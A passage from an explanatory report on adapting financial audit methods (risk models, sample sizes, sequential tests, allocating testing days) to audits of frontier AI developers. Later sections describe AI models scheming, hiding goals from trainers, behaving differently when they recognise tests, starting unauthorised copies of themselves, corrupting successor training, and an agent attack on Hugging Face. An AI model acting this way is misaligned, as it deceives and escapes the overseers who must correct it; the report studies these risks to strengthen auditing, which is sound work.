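For the low-risk claim in the table, the maximum detection risk is 100%, so the formula would let the auditor accept the claim without testing it. However, the Financial Reporting Council's auditing standards require some direct checking of every material class of transactions, account balance and disclosure, whatever the assessed risk. The Council's reasons are that the risk assessment is a judgement and may miss something, and that controls have limits, including that managers may override them. Both reasons apply to AI developers. The 10% inherent risk is only the auditor's estimate, and a manager under pressure to release a model may be able to skip the second team's review.

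Direct checking can be as light as comparing figures with what the auditor expects. For the most serious risks of error, called significant risks, the PCAOB also requires tests of details, in which the auditor examines individual items such as invoices. The UK standard is slightly more flexible because it lets auditors who test the controls over a significant risk use comparisons instead. In an AI audit, tests of details could mean running particular exercises on the model or reading individual transcripts.

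Auditors must always treat fraud risks as significant. The revised IAASB standard, which applies to accounting periods beginning on or after 15 December 2026, warns that methods that find errors may miss fraud. Fraud by managers is especially hard to detect because they can often alter records or bypass controls. Auditors must therefore assume a risk that managers will override controls at every company, however honest those managers seem. They must examine accounting entries and adjustments, look for bias in estimates, and check whether unusual transactions had a real business purpose. An AI auditor could similarly examine manual corrections to test scores and decisions to discard failed runs, particularly those made just before a release.

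The standard also requires auditors to presume a risk of fraud in how a company records revenue. An AI standard could include a similar presumption for scores just below a danger threshold, where a small change in the scoring could let the company avoid extra safeguards.

These rules have not made auditors reliable at catching fraud. The SEC, in *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, reported recent shortcomings in how auditors of US companies do this work. Brundage and colleagues also consider the record weak, and conclude that AI audit regimes should either explicitly exclude some kinds of deception from their scope or invest in unusually deep access, intensive testing and strong deterrents against misrepresentation.

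### The Digital Services Act's version

The European Union already uses the terms of the audit risk model outside accounting. Its Digital Services Act (DSA) requires independent audits of online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) requires the auditor to analyse inherent, control and detection risk for each legal obligation before the audit work begins, and to update the analysis as evidence comes in. The auditor then chooses methods that reduce the risks enough for reasonable assurance. The regulation does not include the model's formula or any percentages.

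Its definition of a misstatement is broader than an accountant might expect, because it covers errors and omissions, intentional or not, in the test environment that the platform gives the auditor. Similar wording in an AI rule would cover a developer that gave its auditor a misleading test environment.

Unlike in accounting, however, the three factors in the regulation do not describe the chance of a single error getting past successive checks. Inherent risk is the risk that the platform breaks its obligations, while control and detection risk concern misstatements in what the platform gives the auditor. A platform can break its obligations without misstating anything, so an auditor cannot simply multiply the three factors.

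For every obligation, DSA auditors must test the platform's internal controls and analyse information about its compliance. Direct tests of compliance, such as experiments with a recommendation algorithm, are required only if the auditors have reasonable doubts or consider such a test necessary. Doubts can come from the auditors' own scepticism, outside reports or events during the audit. This requirement is weaker than the PCAOB's rule for significant risks, which requires tests of details even when nothing looks wrong.

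When auditors rely on samples, the Commission requires them to choose the sample size and method to minimise detection risk, without interference from the platform, and to justify the choice in their report. The samples must also be representative. Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues argue in *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) that representativeness is difficult to achieve because auditors usually can't obtain an ideal reference set. Outside auditors have imperfect access to data, and people disagree about which posts break the law or the platform's terms.

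When auditors take a sample also affects what they find. Posts sampled before moderation show what users upload, while later samples omit whatever the platform has removed. Sekwenz and colleagues also report criticism of the audit process as opaque and arbitrary. They propose choosing a sampling method for each type of risk and combining it with legal analysis of the content. Similarly, an AI auditor who samples conversations cannot measure how often filters block harmless requests if the sample excludes blocked ones.

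### Objections to the model

Multiplying the factors seems to assume they are independent, which is unlikely in an AI audit. If the developer and the auditor use the same elicitation techniques, they will probably miss the same abilities. Suppose the auditor's tests catch 87.5% of dangerous abilities in general, but only half of those the developer's checks missed. In the first case in the table, audit risk would then be 80% × 50% × 50%, or 20%, rather than 5%.

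The formula still works if detection risk means the chance that the auditor misses an error the developer also missed. But this chance is harder to estimate, and an auditor who measures detection power on ordinary problems will overstate how well they detect these errors. One remedy is to use methods that the developer did not use.

Another objection is that AI auditors have little history from which to estimate the factors. Mökander (2023), in *Auditing of AI*, traces modern financial auditing back to a British law of 1844 and warns that the analogy with AI audits is limited. Bank regulators have long-established guidance on managing the risks of statistical models, but *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) notes that this guidance excludes generative and agentic AI. An inherent risk of 80% may therefore be little more than a guess. If the auditor estimates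 inherent risk at 20% when the true figure is 80%, the formula permits a detection risk of 50%, and the actual audit risk is 20%.

An auditor with no basis for estimating inherent and control risk can instead assume the worst and set both at 100%, which limits detection risk to 5%. But if every claim gets the maximum, the model no longer helps the auditor decide where to test most. It may be more useful to publish a range of estimates and the testing each would require, so that readers can see how much the conclusion depends on the estimates.

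Dishonesty is harder to plan for. Managers who want to pass off a false claim raise inherent risk, and they can also raise control risk by weakening the company's checks. If both reach 100%, an auditor who planned for a detection risk of 12.5% faces an audit risk of 12.5% instead of 5%. The auditor could allow for this by reducing detection risk to 5%, but managers may be able to raise detection risk too, for example by falsifying records. The auditor then has no sound basis for calculating how likely the tests are to miss a false claim.

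The IAASB deals with fraud outside the formula. Auditors who find fraud must reconsider the evidence they already have and the reliability of management's representations, and in exceptional circumstances they must consider withdrawing from the audit. The formula is therefore a better guide to the amount of testing needed for honest mistakes than for deception.

### What internal audit could add

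A developer can make its checks harder for managers to override by setting up an internal audit function. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (2023) describes it as a team that evaluates whether a company's risk management, controls and governance are adequate and effective. Gomez and colleagues write that these teams report directly to the board and are standard in listed companies and financial firms.

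Gomez and colleagues suggest that an AI developer's internal auditors could work at three levels, examining whether dangerous-capability evaluations reflect the model's real behaviour, whether security and monitoring systems work, and whether the company's procedures for approving releases are sound. Findings about models would go out of date fastest and findings about governance slowest. In December 2025, they found little evidence that existing assurance covered governance across a whole company. Outside assessments also largely missed the risks of using models internally before release. A permanent internal team could cover these areas more easily than an outside evaluator with a week of access.

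An external auditor should still treat internal audit as one of the developer's own checks, and test it before relying on it. If internal audit reduced control risk in the first case from 50% to 25%, the maximum detection risk would double to 25%. Internal auditors can also help the external auditor decide where to look. The IAASB requires external auditors to ask internal auditors about any fraud they know of or suspect, and about weaknesses in the controls meant to prevent it.

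The EU's Code of Practice requires signatories to make someone responsible for assessing how well they manage systemic risk, and to report the results to the board or an equivalent body. It does not require them to have an internal audit team.

An in-house audit team keeps sensitive information within the company but is less independent than an outside firm. Gomez and colleagues see advantages in combining the two, with an internal head of audit who brings in outside specialists. They base their case on auditing standards and theory, not on results from AI developers. They also note the concern that internal auditors may struggle to stay independent in fast-moving, founder-led companies. An external auditor can look for signs of this by reading what the team reported to the board and checking whether managers acted on it.

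## How many tests support a conclusion

To turn a limit on detection risk into a number of tests, the auditor first has to pick the smallest failure rate that would matter, since no set of tests catches every problem. A failure is any result that counts against the claim, such as a harmful answer or an incorrect reported score.

Suppose a model fails on 5% of the inputs that a claim covers. One test on a randomly chosen input misses the problem 95% of the time. Two independent tests both miss it with probability 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%, and n tests all miss it with probability 0.95ⁿ. Setting that equal to the chance of missing that the auditor accepts, and solving for n, gives:

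n = ln(accepted chance of missing) / ln(1 − failure rate)

The auditor rounds the answer up. In the worked example for the audit risk model, detection risk could be at most 12.5% if the auditor relied on the developer's checks, and 6.25% otherwise. At a 5% failure rate, the auditor needs 41 tests in the first case and 55 in the second.

| Accepted chance of missing | Failure rate 5% | Failure rate 1% | Failure rate 1 in 1,000 |
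|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 41 | 207 | 2,079 |
| 6.25% | 55 | 276 | 2,772 |
| 5% | 59 | 299 | 2,995 |
| 1% | 90 | 459 | 4,603 |

Greater confidence requires fairly few extra tests. At a 5% failure rate, each halving of the chance of missing the problem adds 13 or 14 tests. But detecting a failure rate ten times lower with the same confidence takes about ten times as many tests.

Showing with 95% confidence that a failure rate is below a given level takes roughly 3 divided by that rate in tests, all without a failure. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, also applies this "rule of three" in reverse. If none of the 520 harmful requests in the widely used AdvBench set produces a harmful answer, the failure rate is below about 0.57%, or 1 in 174, with 95% confidence. Of the eight public test suites Kaur examined, seven had the 299 prompts needed for a 1% rate.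 The largest had 2,100, too few for a rate of 1 in 1,000.

These figures apply only to the kind of input the tests sampled. Kaur compared two public sets of harmful prompts with 9,089 real user queries and found that the prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the queries. A test that finds no failures on such prompts does not set an upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use. The prompts may still resemble real attacks, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

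### Repeating a sample of the developer's evaluations

An auditor who repeats a developer's evaluations picks from a fixed list of results and has no reason to pick the same one twice. A sample without repeats is more likely to include an error than one of the same size with repeats, because each time a result proves correct, any errors must be among the fewer results that remain.

Take an illustrative list of 60 reported results, 3 of them wrong. The chance that k randomly chosen repeats miss all three errors is:

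(60 − k)(59 − k)(58 − k) / (60 × 59 × 58)

Repeating 10 results gives a 43% chance of finding at least one error, repeating 30 gives 88%, and repeating 38 gives 95.5%. The formula for independent tests would have given 59 instead of 38.

If 12 results on the list were wrong, repeating 12 tests would give the auditor a 95% chance of catching at least one of them. If only one were wrong, the auditor would have to repeat 57 tests for the same chance. A modest sample is therefore likely to expose widespread carelessness but will probably miss a single altered score.

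The closer a score is to its threshold, the fewer errors it takes to change the conclusion. In the invented cyber example, the model solved 6 of 40 exercises and the threshold was 20, so the conclusion would change only if the developer had missed at least 14 solved exercises. An auditor who repeated 7 of the 40 would have a 96% chance of catching at least one of those 14 errors. If the reported score were 19, one error could change the conclusion, and the auditor would have to repeat nearly every exercise recorded as unsolved to be likely to catch it.

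All these probabilities depend on random selection. In its simplest form, as Sekwenz and colleagues define it, every item has an equal chance of inclusion. The probabilities do not hold if the developer suggests which results to repeat, or if the errors are in places the auditor is unlikely to check.

A mismatch also does not prove that the developer made a mistake, since a model can respond differently to the same input. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested whether Llama 3.1 8B, a small older model, refused harmful requests. A single run disagreed with the majority result of 20 runs for about 7.5% of prompts. If cyber exercises varied as much, an auditor who repeated 38 correct results once each could expect about three mismatches by chance. Running each exercise several times helps separate this variation from real errors.

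### Auditing whether staff understand their work

The same arithmetic applies when auditors examine people. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* warns that staff at leading developers may approve work they do not understand, because AI now writes most of the code there. It proposes that auditors select pieces of research and question the people responsible, who must explain the work without AI assistance. If nobody on the team can explain an important part, the work fails the audit, and any release that depends on it must wait until the team fixes the problem.

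The paper calculates how many randomly selected audits would be needed to find at least one failure:

| Chance of finding a failure | If 5% of the work would fail | If 10% would fail | If 25% would fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 14 audits | 7 audits | 3 audits |
| 90% | 45 audits | 22 audits | 9 audits |
| 99% | 90 audits | 44 audits | 17 audits |

If 25% of the work would fail an audit, 17 audits per quarter give a 99% chance of finding at least one failure, which would trigger closer scrutiny. The paper calls this a modest budget, and it is enough to detect a widespread loss of understanding. But 17 passes would only rule out failure rates above about 16%, with 95% confidence.

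The paper advises auditors to choose work that is important or novel, to cover different parts of the company, and to follow up signs of too little human review, which become more important as failures become rarer. It also recommends choosing some work at random, or taking a random sample from each unit, to follow trends. The detection figures hold only for random audits. Targeted audits may find failures sooner, but their pass rate does not show how common failures are across the company.

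The figures also hold only if failures are independent. That is doubtful here, because a team that relies too heavily on AI for one project probably does so for others. Auditing 17 projects from three teams would therefore reveal less about the company than auditing one project from each of 17 teams.

### Related tests and imperfect graders

Model tests have a similar weakness, because developers often produce many prompts from a few templates. Kaur uses a standard correction from survey statistics called the design effect:

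design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in each related group, and ρ is the correlation between their results. Dividing the number of tests by the design effect gives the effective sample size. If groups average 10 prompts and the correlation is 0.1, the design effect is 1.9, so 41 tests provide about as much information as 22 independent ones. The chance of missing a 5% failure rate is then roughly 33% instead of 12.5%. Kaur cautions that this is an approximation and recommends modelling the dependence directly.

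Running one prompt many times creates the same problem. *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026) ran prompts three times each on several models. No run failed in 81.7% of the prompt and model pairs, and a small subset of pairs accounted for most of the failures. An auditor who runs ten prompts 100 times each can report 1,000 tests but could easily miss that subset.

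Reports are not always clear about what was counted. Anthropic's model card for Claude 2, which Kaur uses as an example, reports harmful responses on 4 of 328 prompts, but Anthropic sampled five responses per prompt. A reader can estimate how many prompts are dangerous, but not how many of the responses users would receive are harmful.

Expert red teaming needs a different way of counting trials. If a specialist tries 100 attacks and bases each on the results of the last, Kaur counts the whole campaign as one trial. A second trial would have to use another specialist or random seed, and no information from the first.

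Grading is another source of error, because a grader model that misses some failures makes them look rarer than they are. If the grader detects 80% of failures, a true failure rate of 5% will appear as 4%, and the auditor will need 51 tests instead of 41 to keep the chance of detecting no failures at 12.5%.

Graders also raise false alarms. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a correction that, applied to a failure rate, becomes:

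true rate = (measured rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

A grader's sensitivity is the share of real failures it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable answers it passes. If the grader in the example has a specificity of 98%, it will report a failure rate of 5.9%, which the formula corrects to 5%.

The auditor has to estimate both quantities by comparing the grader's judgements with those of humans, as AISI does when it calibrates automatic graders against experts. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that diagnostic checks can expose a poor grader but do not fully correct its results. A calibration shared between models can also mislead if the grader is more accurate on some models than on others, so an auditor should not assume that a grader calibrated on last year's model is equally accurate on a new one.

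### Failures too rare to sample

Kaur calculates that finding, with 95% confidence, a failure that occurs once in 10,000 tests takes 29,956 independent tests, and one that occurs once in 100,000 takes 299,572. Auditors might be able to run that many automated questions, but they cannot run that many long agent tasks or expert red-teaming sessions.

Failures this rare can still matter. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) found that harmful outputs were often rare in models that seemed safe, but would still occur at the scale of real deployment. If a service handled 10 million conversations a day, a rate of 1 in 100,000 would mean 100 harmful conversations daily.

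Kaur also measures how much a clean result should change an auditor's mind. If the auditor is trying to tell a model with a 1% failure rate from one with a 0.5% rate, a clean run of 520 prompts shifts the odds towards the safer model by a factor of about 14. If the rates are 0.1% and 0.05%, the same run shifts the odds by a factor of only 1.3, because both models would often pass.

When failures are too rare to find by ordinary sampling, the auditor needs a different method. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* proposes changing the model's internal activations to create a deliberately unsafe version, then using that version to estimate how often the original would produce the worst outputs. This takes far fewer samples than testing the original until it fails. However, it requires the model's weights, so an auditor with black-box access cannot use it, and it relies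 on a language model to recognise the harmful outputs.

### Stopping when the evidence is sufficient

The formula assumes that the auditor fixes the number of tests in advance, but auditors look at results as they come in, and this can undermine the conclusion. Suppose an auditor who wants 59 clean tests starts a new batch whenever a batch contains a failure. If the true failure rate is 5%, a single batch has about a 5% chance of being clean. The chance of getting at least one clean batch in ten is 39%, so reporting only the clean batch would be badly misleading.

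One protection is to settle the plan before testing. AISI wrote that it documented and approved its experiments, including a draft of the report, before it began work on the model. Sequential testing is more flexible, because the auditor can check the results after each test and stop once the evidence is strong enough.

The method works like a bet. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026) describes the running score as a bettor's winnings in a game that is fair if the statement under test is true. Large winnings are therefore evidence against the statement. In this illustrative version, an auditor bets against the statement that the failure rate is at least 5%, expecting it to be nearer 1%:

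1. The auditor starts with a stake of 1.
2. After each clean test, the auditor multiplies the stake by 0.99/0.95, or about 1.04.
3. After each failure, the auditor multiplies it by 0.01/0.05, or 0.2.
4. The auditor stops and rejects the statement if the stake reaches 20.

If the true failure rate is 5% or more, the stake has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, however often the auditor checks it. With no failures, the stake reaches 20 after 73 tests, whereas a fixed plan needs 59. One failure raises the total to 113 but would make the fixed plan fail. Abraham Wald developed a test of this kind, the sequential probability ratio test, in the 1940s. According to *Anytime-valid testing with e-values and confirmatory adaptive designs* (2026), the betting version for two simple hypotheses is equivalent to Wald's test without its rule for stopping early in the statement's favour.

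Sequential tests can require few observations when the auditor already knows the system's weakness. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, simulated an AI system that answered chemistry questions poorly. An auditor who already knew this could demonstrate it with as few as 15 to 25 observations. Auditors who had to find the weakness themselves needed more.

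Passing a system takes longer. In Zhou and colleagues' method, the auditor sets a budget for finding a weak area. They prove that no valid test of this kind can reliably pass the system before using up that budget. In their simulations, systems with weaknesses often passed when the auditor searched poorly. They warn that readers could mistake such a pass for proof that the system is robust.

Sequential methods can also help decide when to stop looking for new kinds of failure. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) gives a way to calculate an upper limit on the chance that the next session will reveal a new kind of failure. In a test on about 5,000 real sessions with coding agents, which contained 538 kinds of failure, the method needed an average of 3,045 sessions with perfect labels to bring the limit below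 10%.

Li and colleagues used an imperfect automatic grader and checked some of its decisions, which took 8,943 sessions but only 896 true labels. This is a good trade if expert time is scarce and running the model is cheap. But a 10% chance of a new failure is high when the harm could be severe, and the method treats a minor coding mistake and the deletion of a database alike.

AISI's early testing plan applied the same idea to types of test. It began with quick automated tests. A worrying or surprising result led to more intensive manual testing, then to full expert red teaming. This saves effort when a model is clearly weak, but if the automated tests miss an ability, the deeper tests may never happen. AISI listed as an open question how far the automated tests could substitute for the more intensive ones.

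### Why more runs cannot replace better elicitation

All these calculations deal with sampling error, the chance that a limited number of tests gives an unrepresentative result. They don't account for weak elicitation, where the test fails to bring out what the model can do. If a model needs an hour to break into a system and the test stops after ten minutes, the model will fail every time, and even a thousand failed runs wouldn't show that it lacks the ability.

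In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured how much the results of six OpenAI and Anthropic models change when the models can process far more tokens (short pieces of text) than usual. They also let the models submit more than one answer, and in half of the runs told them whether each answer was right.

| Benchmark | Usual limit | Larger limit | Average gain |
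|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million tokens | 10 million | 11.7 percentage points |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 percentage points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 percentage points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath sample had only 12 problems. Feedback also contributed, and without it the gain on Humanity's Last Exam was 8.3 percentage points. Even so, testing under the usual limits clearly missed some of what the models could do.

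McFadyen and colleagues also analysed 71 capture-the-flag exercises. All ten models tested on them were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so even these scores may understate their abilities. Newer models generally gained more from large token budgets, so an auditor who keeps the same token budget from year to year may increasingly underestimate newer models.

Weak elicitation sets a floor under detection risk. Suppose there is a 30% chance that the auditor's method cannot bring out a dangerous ability at all, and that otherwise the ability shows up in 5% of tests. The chance of missing it after n tests is:

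0.30 + 0.70 × 0.95ⁿ

After 41 tests, the detection risk is about 39%, and more tests cannot bring it below 30%. An auditor who needs a detection risk of 12.5% has to improve the method.

Kaur recommends measuring how good the method is with a positive control, a model known to have the ability in question. If the auditor's red team brings out the ability in 9 out of 10 campaigns against the control, an unsuccessful campaign against a new model is informative. The auditor also needs to know how often the method appears to succeed against acceptably safe models. In one of Kaur's illustrative cases, the rates are 90% for dangerous models and 10% for safe ones, so one unsuccessful campaign reduces the odds of danger by a factor of 9. If both rates were 90%, an unsuccessful campaign would not change the odds.

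A control is not conclusive, because the new model may need different prompts or tools, or may deliberately underperform. AISI warned that elicitation can also overstate a model's abilities if testers use the same tasks to improve the prompts and to measure the result, so it kept separate tasks for each purpose.

In the invented cyber example, sampling error is a smaller worry than whether the model had enough budget and good enough tools. The model solved 6 of the 40 exercises. If those exercises are a random sample of the relevant tasks, the model can solve between roughly 6% and 30% of such tasks, with 95% confidence. Even the upper figure is well below the 50% threshold, so re-running the exercises under the same conditions would do little to test the claim. The auditor would learn more by giving the model a larger budget and better tools on the 34 exercises it did not solve.

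If the score reaches 15 and is still rising when the budget runs out, the auditor cannot conclude that it would stay below 20. A score that levels off is better evidence, although McFadyen and colleagues caution that time limits or poor handling of long tasks can also cause a plateau. They recommend reporting scores across a range of budgets, which would let readers see whether the score was still rising when the test ended.

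## Dividing testing effort across risk areas and over time

An audit usually covers several claims, and one of them can take up most of the auditor's time, leaving less for the others. For example, a team might have to divide 100 working days among three claims, one each about cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control.

### Rules for splitting the days

The simplest rule is to give each risk area an equal share of testing effort. This requires no estimates and leaves little room for dispute, but a modest harm gets as much testing as a catastrophic one.

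An auditor can instead divide the days by severity, so that an area with twice the potential harm gets twice the time. Internal auditors do something similar in the risk-based planning that Gomez and colleagues describe, where they set priorities by the organisation's risks instead of rotating through its departments, and the board approves the plan. But dividing time by severity alone doesn't account for what a day of testing can achieve. If one week settles the biology claim, a second week adds nothing, however severe the harm would be.

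Auditors can divide testing by the expected reduction in undetected harm, which accounts for both the harm in each area and the power of tests to detect it. The auditor estimates how much harm another day of testing would uncover in each area, and spends the day where the estimate is highest. However, the estimates of both harm and detection power may be little more than guesses. To guard against bad guesses, an auditor can combine any of these rules with a minimum amount of testing for every area.

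Where outside testing is most useful also depends on what the developer can do itself. According to the Frontier Model Forum, outside assessment is particularly valuable when a model is near or past a dangerous threshold, when the developer introduces a new kind of safeguard, and in highly specialised or classified fields where the developer may lack data or expertise. In those cases an outsider is more likely to find something the developer missed.

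### A worked split of 100 days

The following example works through the rule based on expected reduction. All its figures are illustrative. The harm left in an area after testing is:

harm left = w × exp(−k × t)

Here t is the number of days of testing, k is the detection power per day, and w is the expected harm if the claim is wrong, measured in the same unit for all areas. The term exp(−k × t) is the chance that the auditor hasn't found the problem after t days. With k = 0.05, the auditor finds about 5% of the remaining problems each day.

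Suppose cyber has w = 10 and k = 0.05, biology has w = 20 and k = 0.05, and loss of control has w = 20 and k = 0.02. Before any testing, the total is 50. The first day of testing in each area removes about w × k, which is 0.5 in cyber, 1.0 in biology and 0.4 in loss of control. Later days remove less because fewer problems remain to find.

If the last day in biology removed more harm than the last day in cyber, the auditor could improve the plan by moving a day from cyber to biology. The best split is therefore the one where the last day removes the same amount, λ, in every area that gets any time:

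t = ln(w × k / λ) / k

The auditor picks the λ that makes the days add up to 100. Here λ is about 0.17, and the split is 22 days for cyber, 35 for biology and 43 for loss of control. Loss of control gets the most time, although its first day removes the least, because its daily yield falls more slowly. After 20 days, a day of biology testing removes 0.37, down from 1.0 at the start, while a day on loss of control still removes 0.27, down from 0.4.

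This plan leaves 15.3 of the original 50 units of harm. Allocating the days by severity gives 20, 40 and 40 days and leaves 15.4 units, while equal shares leave 15.9. With these figures, an auditor using a cruder rule would do almost as well.

In the example, all three claims are equally likely to be wrong. When the likelihoods differ, the auditor can multiply each w by that claim's inherent and control risk. The harm estimates are harder to settle, since people disagree about how bad a loss of control would be. Raising w for loss of control from 20 to 60 would increase its share from 43 days to 67.

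The split between risk areas also depends on the total number of days. With fewer than about 14 days, this rule would put all of them into biology, where the first days achieve the most. Loss of control would get no time until the total passed about 23 days, so an evaluator with a single week, as some have had in practice, would not test for it.

### When a problem is hard to detect

People who work on loss of control disagree about how much the tests reveal. Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies this risk, argues that current alignment assessments are less reliable than developers claim. Redwood says METR broadly shares the developers' view but is less certain. One reason for doubt is that models may recognise when they are being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, warned that a deceptive model could then appear harmless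 during the test and behave differently once deployed.

Suppose the sceptics are right and k for loss of control is 0.005 instead of 0.02. The best split becomes 34 days for cyber, 48 for biology and 18 for loss of control. The potential harm from loss of control is still 20, but the auditor spends less than half as long on it as before because each day of testing achieves so little. After 18 days, if a problem exists, there is a 91% chance that the auditor has missed it, and 18.3 of the 20 units of harm remain. If k fell below about 0.003, the rule would assign no time to loss of control.

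A low share for an area therefore means that the auditor's methods are poor, not that the area is safe. A report that said only "no problems found in 18 days" would hide this, so the auditor should also report the estimated chance of having missed something.

The table shows how each plan performs if k for loss of control is 0.02 and if it is 0.005.

| Plan | Days for cyber, biology and loss of control | Harm left if k = 0.02 | Harm left if k = 0.005 |
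|---|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | 33, 33, 33 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
| By severity | 20, 40, 40 | 15.4 | 22.8 |
| By expected reduction, assuming k = 0.02 | 22, 35, 43 | 15.3 | 22.9 |
| By expected reduction, assuming k = 0.005 | 34, 48, 18 | 17.6 | 21.9 |
| As above, with at least 25 days per area | 31, 44, 25 | 16.5 | 22.0 |

The last two rows support minimum coverage as protection against a bad estimate of k. A minimum of 25 days per area raises the harm left by only 0.1 if the auditor is right that k is 0.005, and lowers it by 1.1 if k is really 0.02. Spending some time in the area is also the only way to learn what k is, for instance by trying the method on a model with a known problem.

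The table also shows the value of better methods. When k falls from 0.02 to 0.005, every plan leaves at least 4 more units of harm, far more than the auditor can recover by rearranging the days. If the auditor spent 20 of the 100 days improving the loss-of-control tests and raised k back to 0.02, the best split of the remaining 80 days would leave 19.1 units of harm instead of 21.9. The work on methods would be worthwhile even if it took 32 days, assuming it succeeds, which nobody can guarantee for a problem as unsettled as evaluation awareness.

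The formula also doesn't account for weak elicitation, which keeps detection risk from falling below a minimum however long the auditor tests. If that minimum is 30%, 6 of the 20 units in loss of control would remain. With k at 0.02, the best plan would then give that area 35 days instead of 43.

Several teams can share the work of giving every risk area its minimum testing. Brundage and colleagues accept that individual audits may focus on particular domains, as long as auditors together cover the whole field. This suits a profession with few specialists, but each team may assume that another has covered a difficult area. Brundage and colleagues would make a lead auditor responsible for coordinating the specialists and checking that their work covers enough for the audit's scope and assurance level.

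### Sound tests that mislead about the company

Splitting testing days by risk area can leave whole parts of a company untested. Brundage and colleagues warn that auditors tend to examine what is easiest to see instead of what matters most for risk. They describe four "abstraction errors", in which a correct finding about one part leads to a wrong conclusion about the whole.

Portfolio blindness occurs when the auditor tests the most visible or best-behaved system and treats it as typical. A developer may also have unfinished versions, research models, previews for partners and versions adapted for particular customers. Some customers run a copy in a data centre they control. A clean result for the flagship model is true of that model but is weak evidence about the others.

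Configuration drift can come from new tools, relaxed filters, or changes to the standing instructions, the memory or the rules for routing requests between models. The developer can make such a change for only some users or at certain times of day, so an auditor who checks the public product once could easily miss it.

Parts that are each safe can also be unsafe together. A model might refuse a harmful request in one chat yet help with it piece by piece across several. Testing the model alone can also overstate the danger, because a model with dangerous abilities may pose little risk inside a system with strong controls.

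The last error is a boundary mismatch in security, where a well-protected public product hides weak protection of the training systems or model weights. Brundage and colleagues note that thieves have taken research-related intellectual property from at least two frontier AI companies, and think there have probably been more cases that are not publicly known.

Suppose that, in the worked example, the public model accounts for only 60% of the potential cyber harm, and an internal model that the auditor never sees accounts for the rest. After 22 days on the public model, the auditor would calculate that 3.3 of the 10 units remain. The true figure would be 6.0, because all 4 units from the internal model would remain. More days on the public model could never bring the total below 4.

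Before dividing up the testing days, the auditor needs a list of what the company has. Brundage and colleagues want lead auditors to examine computing hardware and governance as well as models. A company that cannot account for its computing power may have an undisclosed training run, or may just keep poor records. Knowing who wrote a document and what incentives they had helps the auditor decide how far to trust it.

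However, Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher quoted by NPR, says that moving from a model to a system, and then to several agents working together, adds many sources of variation to the result. This would usually lower a wider test's detection power per day. In the cyber example, a test that covered both models would beat 22 days on the public model only if its k stayed above about 0.023, roughly half the original value. An auditor who cannot keep k that high may do better with a narrow test, provided the report lists the systems the test leaves out.

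### Choosing when to test

Outsiders have often tested the final checkpoint, the version of the model the developer is about to release. The main alternatives suit different claims.

| When | What it suits | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before release | Abilities that the public could misuse, and the safeguards against them | Little time, and staff may already be using the model |
| During training | Harmful tendencies that later training might hide | Sensitive data and unproven methods |
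| After an incident | Controls that failed in practice | The harm may already have happened |
| At regular intervals | Governance, security and incident response | Changes between reviews |
| Continuously | Settings and patterns of use that change often | Costly automation and false alarms |

Brundage and colleagues propose timing each part of an audit according to how fast its subject changes. Auditors would examine governance, safety culture and security in depth once or twice a year. They would review training runs, releases and serious incidents as they happened, and use automated monitoring for the behaviour and settings of live products. Brundage and colleagues say the timing should also depend on the size of the risk, the uncertainty and the assurance level.

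Audits of different areas also differ in cost. In Gomez and colleagues' comparison, which deals with internal audit, audits of models are the most expensive and disruptive. They need scarce specialists and repeated tests, and they can delay a release. Audits of governance cost least and need little special equipment. The comparison rates costs as high, medium or low based on judgement rather than measurement. An auditor who relied on these ratings could spend most of the budget on governance because it is cheap, but a well-run approval committee is of limited use if the test results it receives are wrong.

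### Testing before the final checkpoint

Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final checkpoint is too late for some of the worst risks. A developer may use a model internally long before releasing it. During that time, a misaligned model could start unauthorised copies of itself or corrupt the training of its successor. Many risks also depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model, for example on whether its monitors cover every internal use. Tests of the final model can't assess those procedures, and evaluation awareness makes the test results less reliable.

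Apollo cites the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as an example of a problem that arose much earlier in development. The example supports Apollo's point about timing, since a test just before release could not have prevented an attack that had already happened. It is weaker evidence that an earlier outside test would have caught the problem.

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) makes a more specific proposal, which concerns scheming. A scheming model secretly pursues goals its developers did not intend and hides its intentions or abilities from them. Apollo argues that such a model can escape detection only if it is good at choosing when to misbehave and its developers understand its reasoning too poorly to predict what it would do in other situations.

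An earlier version of the model might not meet both conditions. It could openly reason about pleasing its trainers to keep its own goals, and further training could then remove the visible reasoning but leave the goals. An auditor who tested only the final version would see nothing wrong. Apollo thinks scheming is likely easier to spot during training, but is very uncertain about this. If a model hid its scheming throughout, neither kind of test would find it.

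Apollo describes three kinds of assessment, each of which answers something the others leave open:

- In a checkpoint evaluation, the assessor tests versions saved during training. The developer can run a fixed set of tests on the assessor's behalf, or give the assessor direct access so that it can follow up on surprising results.
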